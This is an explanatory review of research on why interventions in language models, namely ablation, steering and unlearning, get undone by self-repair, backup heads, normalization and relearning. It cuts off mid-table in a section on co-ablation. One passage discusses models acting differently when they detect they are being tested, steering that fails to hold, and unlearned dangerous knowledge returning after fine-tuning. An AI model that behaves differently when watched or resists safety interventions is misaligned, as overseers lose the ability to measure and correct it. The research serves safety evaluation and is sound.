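# Why interventions on a language model's internal features get undone, and where to intervene instead

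## Language models, interventions on them, and what it means for one to be undone

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Researchers who want to understand one, or make it safer, often intervene on its internal workings. They switch off part of the network, push its internal signals in a chosen direction, or change its stored numbers so that it loses some piece of knowledge. These interventions often do less than intended, or their effect fades.

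After the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this prediction through the network and found three parts that supply the name at the last step. On average, these parts put 59% of their attention on the correct name. In tests of whether each part copies the name it attends to, that name was among its five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average part of the same kind. When the researchers disabled all three parts at once, the model still completed the sentences correctly, and the margin of the right name over the wrong one shrank by only 5%. Other parts that had not normally supplied the name now did so.

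### How a language model computes the next token

A model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-2 small has twelve). A forward pass is one run from the input text to a prediction of the next token.

Each layer adds to the vector that reaches it rather than replacing it. In words, the update rule in *A Geometric Perspective* is new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, and information in it moves only from earlier layers to later ones.

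The two terms in that sum have different functions, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. Attention heads carry information between positions. For the current token, a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of the vectors there, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds the result to the current residual stream. The three name-supplying parts in GPT-2 small are attention heads, which Wang and colleagues call name mover heads. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. Each of its many neurons responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds its own fixed vector in proportion to the response. Heads, MLP layers and single neurons are all called components, as is anything else that adds its output to the residual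 stream.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the final vector by subtracting the average of its entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. Many newer models skip the subtraction. The model then multiplies the result by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. If that gap fell by 5%, the odds would still be roughly 29 to 1.

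Components add their outputs together, so the logit for "Mary" is a sum with one term per component. This is exact only while the normalization divisor stays fixed. If removing a component makes the final vector shorter, the model divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution grows a little.

Components are often poor units of meaning, since a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, summarized in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is superposition, in which many concepts share a smaller number of dimensions. This is possible if few of the concepts are active at once, though it causes some interference. Researchers therefore also work with features. Ferrando and colleagues note that the word has no universally agreed definition, but in practice it tends to mean a direction in the space of activations that tracks a recognizable concept.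 To find such directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries in a very large dictionary of directions. The resulting directions are only candidates, and it takes an intervention to show whether one labeled "cooking" plays any part in how the model produces text about cooking.

### Ablation, steering and unlearning

Ablation replaces the activity of a component or feature and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Zero ablation sets the activity to zero, so a name mover head adds nothing. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a baseline. They switched to mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This output still indicates that a name belongs here, but not which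 one. Resample ablation substitutes the head's output from one other text, such as a sentence about Alice and Tom.

These replacements can differ a good deal in strength. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them all on one scale, using pairs of statements that differ only in the fact they assert, one version true and the other false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activity is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint, 3, carries no information about truth, so setting the neuron to 3 removes its signal exactly. When the model reads the true statement, setting the neuron to 2 inverts the signal, and setting it to 0 produces a "false" signal three times the normal strength. If the two activities were 1 and −1 instead, 0 would be the midpoint and would remove the signal, so two experiments that both report a zero ablation can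 have quite different effects on the model.

Steering leaves every component running and adds a chosen direction to the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the steering vector as a small mathematical offset. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) added a sparse-autoencoder direction for culinary terms at every token while a model answered a question about organizing closets. Smaller models wrote about cooking instead. Weak steering had little effect, and very strong steering made the text incoherent.

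Ablation and steering usually affect a running model only while the researcher applies them. Unlearning changes the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) says that the model should no longer exhibit or retain the knowledge in a chosen set of examples, and should perform as before on everything unrelated. The most obvious method, gradient ascent, changes the weights to raise the model's error on those examples, where ordinary training would lower it. A developer might try this on a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent, hoping to remove that knowledge while keeping the rest of what the model knows about chemistry.

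A method can meet one of the demands, "exhibit" or "retain", without meeting the other. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's internal vectors at each layer before and after unlearning. The vectors are nearly the same through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverge sharply only towards the output. The paper concludes that unlearning mainly changed how the model turns its knowledge into words and left the encoding of that knowledge largely intact. This similarity gives reason to suspect that the knowledge is still usable, but it doesn't prove it.

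### Direct effect and total effect

The name mover heads are puzzling because two sensible measures of importance give different results for them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two measures using definitions from causal inference. The direct effect of changing a component is how much the output changes when the researcher holds every other component at its value from the intact run. The total effect is how much the output changes when later components can recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect.

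Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a small example. A head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, yet ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The remaining 0.3 is self-repair, the part of the lost direct effect that the rest of the forward pass restores. Here is one invented way in which those numbers could arise:

| Contribution to the correct token's logit | Intact model | Head ablated |
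|---|---|---|
| The head | 0.5 | 0 |
| A later head | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| A later MLP layer | −0.3 | −0.15 |
| Everything else | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sum | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Half of the repair comes from a later head that contributes more to the correct token's logit than before. The other half comes from an MLP layer that still lowers that logit, but by less than before, which hides part of the damage.

A toy model by McGrath and colleagues illustrates the extreme case, where the total effect is zero. The output is x plus a later term f. If f always equals −x, the output is zero whatever x is, so ablating x changes nothing. If f is normally zero but equals the usual value of x whenever x is missing, the output keeps its normal value, so ablating x also changes nothing. An experimenter who looks only at the total effect cannot tell whether f erases x or replaces it when it is missing.

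The total effect of an ablation can also be larger than its direct effect. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects, as one would expect of layers whose output mostly feeds later layers. For most of the layers and prompts they measured, however, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though one might expect removing a component to also harm whatever depends on it.

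### Three time scales, and where the loops are

Self-repair takes place within a single forward pass, which Ferrando and colleagues treat as a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links in which no route leads back to its starting point. A feedback loop requires such a route, because a variable's effects must return to influence that variable. McGrath and colleagues describe late MLP layers as having a "negative-feedback" effect, but self-repair is not feedback in this strict sense. A component in layer 11 can offset the lost output of a head in layer 9 by applying its usual function to an unusual input, but it cannot affect layer 9.

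Any reversal within one pass must therefore result from how those later functions already respond to their inputs. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for dormant backup components, which do little until another component is removed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts oppose the ablated one at a fixed strength even in the intact model, so ablation merely lifts that opposition. Another proposal is the iterative inference hypothesis, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) mentions alongside self-repair. It holds that successive layers refine a running representation, so a later layer may make up some of what an earlier one left out.

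Writing more than one token creates a real loop, because each new token joins the input to the next forward pass. A component's output at one token influences which word comes out, and that word influences the same component's activity at the next token. McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B, a large open-weight model, to explain how to calculate probability while they steered it towards "body positions". It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went on to explain probability while the steering was still on. Such recoveries occurred in only 3.8% of this model's steered responses and under 1% of those from four smaller models. The steering did provoke them, since no response contained a restart in 7,892 trials without steering.

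Training is a feedback loop in which the weights determine the model's predictions, the predictions determine the error, and the error determines the next change to the weights. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained the small language model DistilBERT to recognize names in text, then zeroed the weights of the half of its neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After retraining for two passes through the training data, the score was back to 0.915.

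In that experiment the retraining used the original task, so the training error directly reflected the missing ability. Lost abilities can also return without training on the original task. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites several papers in which fine-tuning language models on data with none of the forgotten answers brought the answers back. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar weakness in its own method, which makes a model forget everything outside a chosen domain. Further training on 400 examples from Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction dataset, raised the success rate of attacks on the model to about 40%. In cases like these, training corrects errors on something else and the lost ability returns as a by-product, most likely because the weights still held much of it.

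"Durable" therefore has to be defined for a particular time scale. An ablation is durable within the forward pass if later layers do not reverse its effect. Steering is durable across generation if its effect lasts as the text grows. Unlearning is durable across training if further training does not bring the knowledge back. Testing this requires a baseline, because any model can learn a fact from scratch. *When Forgotten Facts Return*, which studies networks that store facts as links between entities, uses a model retrained without the facts and then given the same fine-tuning as the unlearned model. Whatever the unlearned model recovers beyond that baseline had never been removed. Durability on one time scale is weak evidence of durability on another. *Exclusive Unlearning*, for example, recommends its method only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards.

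### The question, and its bearing on safety

Research on intervening in networks offers two strategies for making a change last. One is to act on hubs, the nodes with far more connections or influence than most. The other is to break the feedback loops that would counter the change. The question is whether either strategy makes ablation, steering and unlearning last, or whether the answer lies elsewhere. Breaking loops cannot prevent self-repair within a forward pass, because a forward pass has no loops. It might still help when a model returns to the topic as it writes, or relearns in training. The opening case is a reason for caution about hubs, because removing all the name mover heads barely mattered, even though they had some of the strongest direct effects of any heads on that task.

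Developers now use these tools when they judge whether a model is safe. Hua describes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* how, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used steering to reduce how often the model remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lists sparse-autoencoder features among the practical tools of its alignment assessment. For the more recent Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic scored audit transcripts using internal readouts, and in 43% of the transcripts the readouts linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how much this awareness changes the model's behavior. Developers could measure the effect by suppressing the awareness and comparing the results, but the comparison is reliable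 only if the suppression survives the later layers and a long transcript. McKenzie and colleagues point out that resistance to steering could protect a model against an attacker who tampers with its activations, but could also defeat a developer's safety intervention.

If a model repairs itself after an ablation, the measured effect understates what the ablated component does. A safety researcher could wrongly conclude that a component doesn't contribute to harmful behavior because other components compensated for its loss during the test. Backup components are even harder to detect. Gong and colleagues show that a perfectly dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant component using any score based on single components in the intact model.

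The danger with unlearning is that an edit can look permanent when it isn't. A model may fail every question about a dangerous subject when its developer tests it, but Barez and colleagues note that a few examples can be enough to restore unlearned knowledge. Anyone who can download the weights or pay for a fine-tuning service can supply those examples.

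## How a model compensates within a single forward pass

### From one sentence pattern to ordinary text

Wang and colleagues came across compensation in GPT-2 small while checking whether they had found every head that copies the right name to the output. They disabled the name mover heads they had found, and the model still succeeded, which showed that they had missed some. To find the heads that now supplied the name, they used path patching, which swaps in a head's output from another sentence along a single route, here the direct route to the logits. They picked the eight heads with the most direct influence after the removal and named them backup name mover heads.

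In the intact model these eight heads had no common role. Four closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues included these backups in the 26-head circuit they mapped for the task, but the circuit was still incomplete. They searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose the gaps. Removing these sets from both the circuit and the full model left their margins up to 3.09 logits apart, compared with an original margin of 3.56.

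A year later McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behavior in a larger model and on a different task. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, with 32 layers, and 1,209 unfinished factual statements such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and tracked the logit of the token the intact model ranked first. When they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed far more to that token's logit, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit, now lowered it less. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

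To measure compensation across all the prompts, they added up the changes in direct effect of every layer after the ablated one. At layer 23, the ablated attention layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in this sum in a linear fit. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. After early layers were ablated, later attention layers contributed considerably to the compensation, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers.

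Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual statements are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads while models read ordinary text, including a million tokens of The Pile, Pythia-1B's training dataset. They found that Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models partly compensated for the loss of many late heads, including some in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so no head or neuron comes after the last layer's heads, and something other than later heads or neurons must have compensated for their loss.

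### Erasure and replacement

Rushing and Nanda define the quantity they measured as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. For a helpful head, a negative value means that later components do worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call that downstream breakage.

The formula does not distinguish between the two kinds of compensation in McGrath and colleagues' toy model, y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input and x normally equals u. In the erasure version, f = −x. In the self-repair version, f = 0 when x = u, and f = u otherwise. Real components do either of these only in part. Rushing and Nanda give an example of partial erasure in which f = −0.7x, so the intact output is 0.3x. Ablating x brings the output to zero, so the total effect is 0.3x while the direct effect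 is x, and the formula counts the 0.7x difference as self-repair.

In that example, the later component shrinks because its input has shrunk, so none of the lost content comes back and the output still ends at zero. For the output to keep its value, as in the self-repair version, f must depend on u as well as x, so the later component needs a route to the input that does not pass through x. An attention head in a later layer can provide one by attending to "Mary" directly. A researcher who wants an ablation to hold has to know which kind of compensation is occurring, because erasure makes the ablation look weaker than the component's direct effect would suggest, while replacement can preserve the behavior.

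### Copy suppression and backup heads

Both kinds occur in the Mary and John sentences. Wang and colleagues had found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero), that lower the score of the right name. They called them negative name movers and guessed that they make the model's predictions less confident, which limits the penalty for a mistake.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" in proportion to that prediction and writes a vector that lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The researchers confirmed both steps from the weights alone. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the head matched a predicted token most strongly with an earlier copy of the same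 token. For 84.70%, attending to a token put it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. When they disabled everything the head does except these two steps, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

Copy suppression produces self-repair without a separate repair mechanism. The name movers predict "Mary", and the negative heads attend to "Mary" and lower that prediction. Without the name movers, there is less of a prediction to suppress, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and subtract less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair by later heads on this task to the two negative heads. These heads also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 is removed, it no longer lowers the prediction before head 11.10, so head 11.10 suppresses it more.

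Backup heads respond in the opposite direction. They attend to "Mary" less while the name movers are predicting it, but once the name movers are gone, they attend to it more and copy it to the output. The signal they respond to is less clear. McDougall and colleagues changed what the later heads read to separate the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit for "Mary" from the rest. This made little difference for most backup heads, so the signal must lie mostly in some other part of the output, which the researchers did not identify. Gong and colleagues search for backup heads by measuring how much more each head matters once the name movers are gone, which doesn't require knowing the signal.

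### Neurons that stop suppressing

In MLP layers, a small number of neurons often produce the same easing of suppression, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the final MLP layer and, on each token where that layer repaired a lot, identified the neuron that repaired the most. That neuron typically lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined.

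The neurons responsible for the repair change from one text to the next. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens. These top contributors also don't account for the layer's whole response, since the researchers estimate that about 40% of its neurons shift slightly after an ablation, in directions that largely cancel out. Removing one short list of neurons therefore wouldn't prevent the repair on every prompt.

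### Repair by normalization

The compensation for ablating a head in Pythia's last layer comes from the final normalization. Ablating a head often shortens the residual stream vector, because the head's output tends to point partly in the same direction as the rest of the vector. When the vector is shorter, the normalization enlarges every remaining contribution.

For a head with nothing after it except this step, Rushing and Nanda derive

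Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE,

where S is the divisor in the intact model, S′ is the divisor after the ablation, and "logit" is the correct token's original logit. Suppose that logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, the ablation removes all of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30. The second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, and 0.29 has been repaired although no head or neuron has changed what it does. A 2% change in the divisor has this much effect because it multiplies the whole logit, which is much larger than one head's share.

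The rescaling depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, resample ablation reduced the divisor on 90.66% of tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and zero ablation on all of them. Across models and layers, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This estimate is rough because the raw percentages were so extreme that they capped each one between 0 and 100 before averaging. They note that the result could almost equally mean that rescaling outweighs the head's entire direct effect in 30% of cases.

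Measuring a single logit also overstates how much this repair preserves the model's preference between two tokens, because rescaling raises the rival token's logit too. Suppose a rival in the example above has a logit of 10, and the head had no direct effect on it. Rescaling raises the rival's logit by 0.2, so the gap between the two tokens shrinks by 0.41, from 5 to 4.59. Without rescaling, the gap would have shrunk by 0.5, so normalization has repaired only 0.09.

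### How much each part contributes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, calculate exactly how these mechanisms combine. They measure the logit gap between the two names in sentences of the Mary and John type. After ablation, the drop in this gap at the output equals the ablated heads' direct contribution minus three terms: the easing of copy suppression, the net extra contribution of all other heads and MLP layers, and the effect of normalization. When they zeroed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that most directly favored the right name, the model recovered 0.97 logits of the drop. Other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 of this and eased suppression supplied 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

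Eased suppression can restore at most 0.41 logits of the right name's margin in GPT-2 XL, because that is all the suppressing heads took away before any heads were removed. With twenty or more heads removed, the other heads and MLP layers contributed at least twice as much to the compensation as eased suppression did.

A model can also compensate for heads that are damaged but not removed. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, using a deliberately crude method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the gap at the output fell by only 0.54. Editing a component's weights therefore doesn't necessarily prevent compensation in the same forward pass.

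Their most important finding for safety work concerns model size. They compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, after ablations that removed the same amount of direct contribution from each.

| Gupta and colleagues' measurement | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression of the right name in the intact model | about 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
| Share of the loss that remains after suppression eases | about 27% | nearly 90% |
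| Share of that remainder offset by other heads | about 80% | about 9% |
| Change in the gap after a loss of 0.5 logits | up by about 0.05 | down by about 0.38 |

The third row comes from a separate set of ablations, with a loss of about 0.8 logits. The smallest model repaired slightly more than it had lost, while the largest repaired about a quarter of its loss. The researchers also report the trend in OPT, another family of models.

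If this holds generally, ablations should be easier to interpret in large models than the early work on GPT-2 small suggested. But the evidence covers only one task and models of up to 12 billion parameters. It also fits poorly with the Hydra study, in which a 7-billion-parameter model restored about 70% of the lost logit. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they differ in task, model family, kind of ablation and whether they removed heads or whole layers. But they show that a model's size alone is not enough to predict how much of an ablation's effect it will undo.

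### A triggered response or a standing one

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether backup components wait for a failure and then switch on, as the word "backup" suggests. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false, and found in each model one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. They then set those neurons to a series of levels, on a scale where 1 is the normal signal, 0 carries no information about truth and −1 is the signal for the opposite statement. At each level, they measured how much 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict.

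A component that switches on after a failure should stay flat as the dose falls and then jump. Most of the 81 followed a straight line instead:

contribution = own + γ × dose,

where "own" is what the component contributes when the upstream signal is absent, and γ is a fixed slope. The researchers fitted each line on three doses and then used it to predict two others. By model, the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at the new doses. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, which means that they push harder against the verdict as the upstream signal grows. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. One such neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the combined margin on a true statement and its false twin by 2.1 in the intact model. When the upstream neurons carried the opposite signal, it raised the margin by about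 1.1.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the release of counterweights is a single clear explanation for self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda had concluded was too noisy to have one. They found the same straight lines in seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, and all seven were counterweights.

The evidence against a sudden switch is good, at least for these tasks. But a negative slope does not show that a component opposes the answer in the intact model. A head that contributes nothing at a dose of 1 and 0.3 at a dose of 0 also has a negative slope (own = 0.3, γ = −0.3), and that head is a backup in the ordinary sense. Erasure and replacement can therefore follow the same law. They differ in the value of "own", the support that remains once the upstream signal is gone.

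*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* reports a related pattern between whole layers, in models with no ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to point partly against the output of the layer before it. The average cosine similarity is about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing one. The next layer's response changed roughly linearly with the scale of the earlier layer's output. GPT-2 does not show this pattern between adjacent layers but still repairs itself, so the pattern cannot be the source of all self-repair.

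### Where repair is weak or absent

An average such as 70% hides wide variation across tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted individual tokens for several heads in Pythia-410M and found that the repair of a single head ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's whole direct effect. When repair exceeded the direct effect, ablating a helpful head improved the model's prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect barely predicted how far the logit would fall.

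Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that induction heads, and the heads that pass along information about the previous token, seem not to be repaired at all. Induction heads continue repeated patterns. If "Harry" came before "Potter" earlier in a text, an induction head helps predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Rushing and Nanda suggest that models may always need such basic operations, so that no later head performs them only when they are missing.

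Ablation can still identify a model's most important components despite this partial repair, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and stand out even when their effect is understated by half. Ablation is most likely to miss components of borderline importance, and those used in narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete.

Duplicated work can make a single ablation misleading in a similar way, even if no component reacts to the loss of another. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small models with four layers of four heads each to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Ye ranked the components by gradient (how sensitive the model's error is to small changes in a component's weights) and by the accuracy lost when each component was ablated. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting, and −0.18 in one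 sorting model.

The disagreement came largely from heads in the models' second layer that had large gradients but seemed to do little. Ablating such components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that ratio uses the average of the individual losses rather than their sum, so part of it reflects the removal of more components.

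Ye concludes that gradients overrate these components. The joint ablation is at least as good evidence that the gradients correctly identified a group the model needed and that the single ablations missed it. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot respond to one another, so the most likely explanation for them is that several do the same job. Nobody has yet shown this pattern in a large pretrained language model, which Ye lists as the next test.

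### Why models repair themselves

Self-repair protects a model against a kind of damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues remark that this looks like a waste of parameters, and researchers have proposed several explanations for why self-repair exists.

Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as a possible cause of compensation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, which rewards networks that can cope with missing parts. The Hydra study showed that dropout is not necessary, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it and still compensated strongly. Dropout might still increase repair, since McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression was weaker in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than in GPT-2. But those models differ from GPT-2 in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout.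 The opposition between adjacent layers is evidence against dropout increasing repair, because the two families that lack this opposition, GPT-2 and Phi, have designs that include dropout.

McGrath and colleagues proposed a different explanation, which they call natural dropout. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks a component by accident, and that a network does better if it can work around the break while the component recovers. To test this, researchers would have to look for such breaks during training and check whether compensation grows after them.

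A simpler possibility is that self-repair is a by-product of something useful in ordinary text. Copy suppression fits this explanation well. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direct effect of head 10.7, GPT-2 small went from somewhat overconfident in its predictions to underconfident. Training could favor such a head because it improves predictions, and the head would then repair the model after an ablation without any training pressure to do so. McDougall and colleagues caution that the better-judged confidence may itself be a side effect of suppressing naive copying, but training could favor the head for either benefit.

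Gupta and colleagues also suggest that this kind of repair may fade in larger models because they need less correction, which leaves less suppression to release. In the four smaller Pythia models, the correct name's lead rises above its final value in the middle layers, and later layers bring it back down. In the two largest, the lead is highest at the output. In the four models whose training history the team examined, suppression broadly rose and fell with the overshoot, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

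The iterative inference hypothesis holds, more broadly, that each layer refines a draft of the final answer. As Rushing and Nanda describe it, an early component writes a signal that some task needs doing, and the first capable head does the task and marks it as done. If that head is missing, the signal remains, and a later capable head reads it and does the task instead. Backup heads would then be ordinary heads that usually don't do the task because an earlier head already has.

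Several observations fit the iterative inference hypothesis. Backup name movers move names in ordinary text even when nothing has been ablated. When researchers gave the backup heads the vector that the name movers normally read, the backups began moving names. Some heads also respond to their own output. One head in GPT-2 Medium contributed less after Rushing and Nanda added three times its output to the vector it reads, as it would if heads did less when their result was already present. The evidence against the hypothesis is that induction heads seem to have no backups, and that some tasks depend on chains of specialized heads in a fixed order, which later layers could not easily repeat. Iterative inference probably describes some of what models do, such as moving names, fairly well, but describes the rest poorly.

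Rushing and Nanda also warn that some self-repair may be an artifact of the experiment. An ablation can produce internal states that no real input would cause, and the model's response to them may reveal little about how it normally works. Repair by normalization is the clearest case, since it follows arithmetically when an ablation shortens the vector. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalization divisor at its value from the run without the ablation.

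However, artifacts are unlikely to explain all of the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues measured straight-line responses that held while the upstream neurons stayed between the values they take on real statements. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. They had swapped one signal for another, which does not necessarily shorten the vector, and they accept that normalization is still a source of repair when a component is deleted.

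## Removing the backups too: ablations that hold

If later components undo part of an ablation, a researcher can ablate those components too, but finding them is hard. Most searches score each component separately, either by ablating it alone or by using gradients to estimate what that ablation would do, and a good backup can score zero under both methods.

### Why single ablations miss backups

In an invented model, component A raises the margin of the right answer over the wrong one by 2 logits. Component B would supply the same 2 logits if A didn't, and component C doesn't affect the answer. A and B form an OR gate because either is enough to supply the 2 logits.

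| Components ablated | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A | 2 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 2 |
| A and C | 2 |
| A and B | 0 |

Ablating any one component leaves the margin at 2, so single ablations can't distinguish A or B from C. Gradients don't help either, because a small change in B's activity has no effect while A is working. Only ablating A and B together reveals that B matters.

Gong and colleagues prove that a whole class of scores has this blind spot. The class covers any score based only on a component's activity in the intact model, the sensitivity of the output to that activity, and the effect of ablating that component alone. According to their proposition, two components can match on all of these, and have no effect when ablated alone, even though one of them becomes important after the researcher removes a chosen set of other components and the other does not. No score in the class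 can tell the two apart. The proof constructs a model whose logits are

base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w,

where q is 1 while the primary component is present and 0 once it is gone, b is the backup's activity, and w is the contribution that favors the right answer. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Once q is 0, the bracket equals b.

The proposition applies to perfectly dormant backups, but real ones show detectable signs in the intact model. In intact GPT-2 small, the eight backup name movers attend to the right name 5.8 times as strongly as other heads do on average. But a researcher can look for this sign only after working out what name movers do. Trying every combination of heads isn't practical, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads form about 17 million sets of four.

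### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues shrink the search by fixing one side of it. The researcher supplies a primary set, meaning the components already known to carry the behavior, and the method looks for whatever becomes important without them. It has five steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set at once. The resulting logits are the new reference.
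4. Ablate each candidate again, on top of the primary set, and record how the logits change from the new reference.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

For a candidate u and a primary set S, the score is

score(u) = E(z_S − z_{S and u}) − E(z_intact − z_u),

where z stands for the logits and its subscript lists what the researcher has ablated. E measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities, and averaged over prompts. If an ablation raises every logit by the same amount, E is zero, which is appropriate because the softmax ignores such a shift.

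Suppose the invented model's vocabulary contains only the right and wrong answers. A margin of 2 gives the right answer a probability of 0.88. Ablating B alone changes nothing. Ablating B after A moves one logit by 2 relative to the other, a change of size 0.88 × 0.12 × 2², or about 0.42. B therefore scores 0.42, and C scores zero. A component with a large but equal effect in both conditions would also score zero, because the score subtracts the effect of ablating the component alone.

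The growth in a candidate's effect also equals an interaction between components. Two components interact when ablating both has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. For A and B, the separate effects are zero and the joint effect is 2, so the interaction is 2. Larger groups can have interactions that don't show up in any pair. If any one of three components could supply the answer, ablating any two would do nothing, and only ablating all three would cause a loss.

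Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a candidate's effect on the logits equals the sum of all interactions that include the candidate and at least one member of the primary set. With three name movers, the sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Ablating the whole primary set at once gives the sum without measuring each term, though terms of opposite sign can cancel.

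The method needs two runs per candidate plus one for the primary set, or 283 runs for the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small. With 48 prompts, this took under six seconds on one GPU. It took six minutes on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 1,024 heads.

### The name movers and their backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the Mary and John task, where Wang and colleagues had already labeled three name movers and eight backups. They zeroed the three name movers and measured each group's direct contribution to the margin.

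| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
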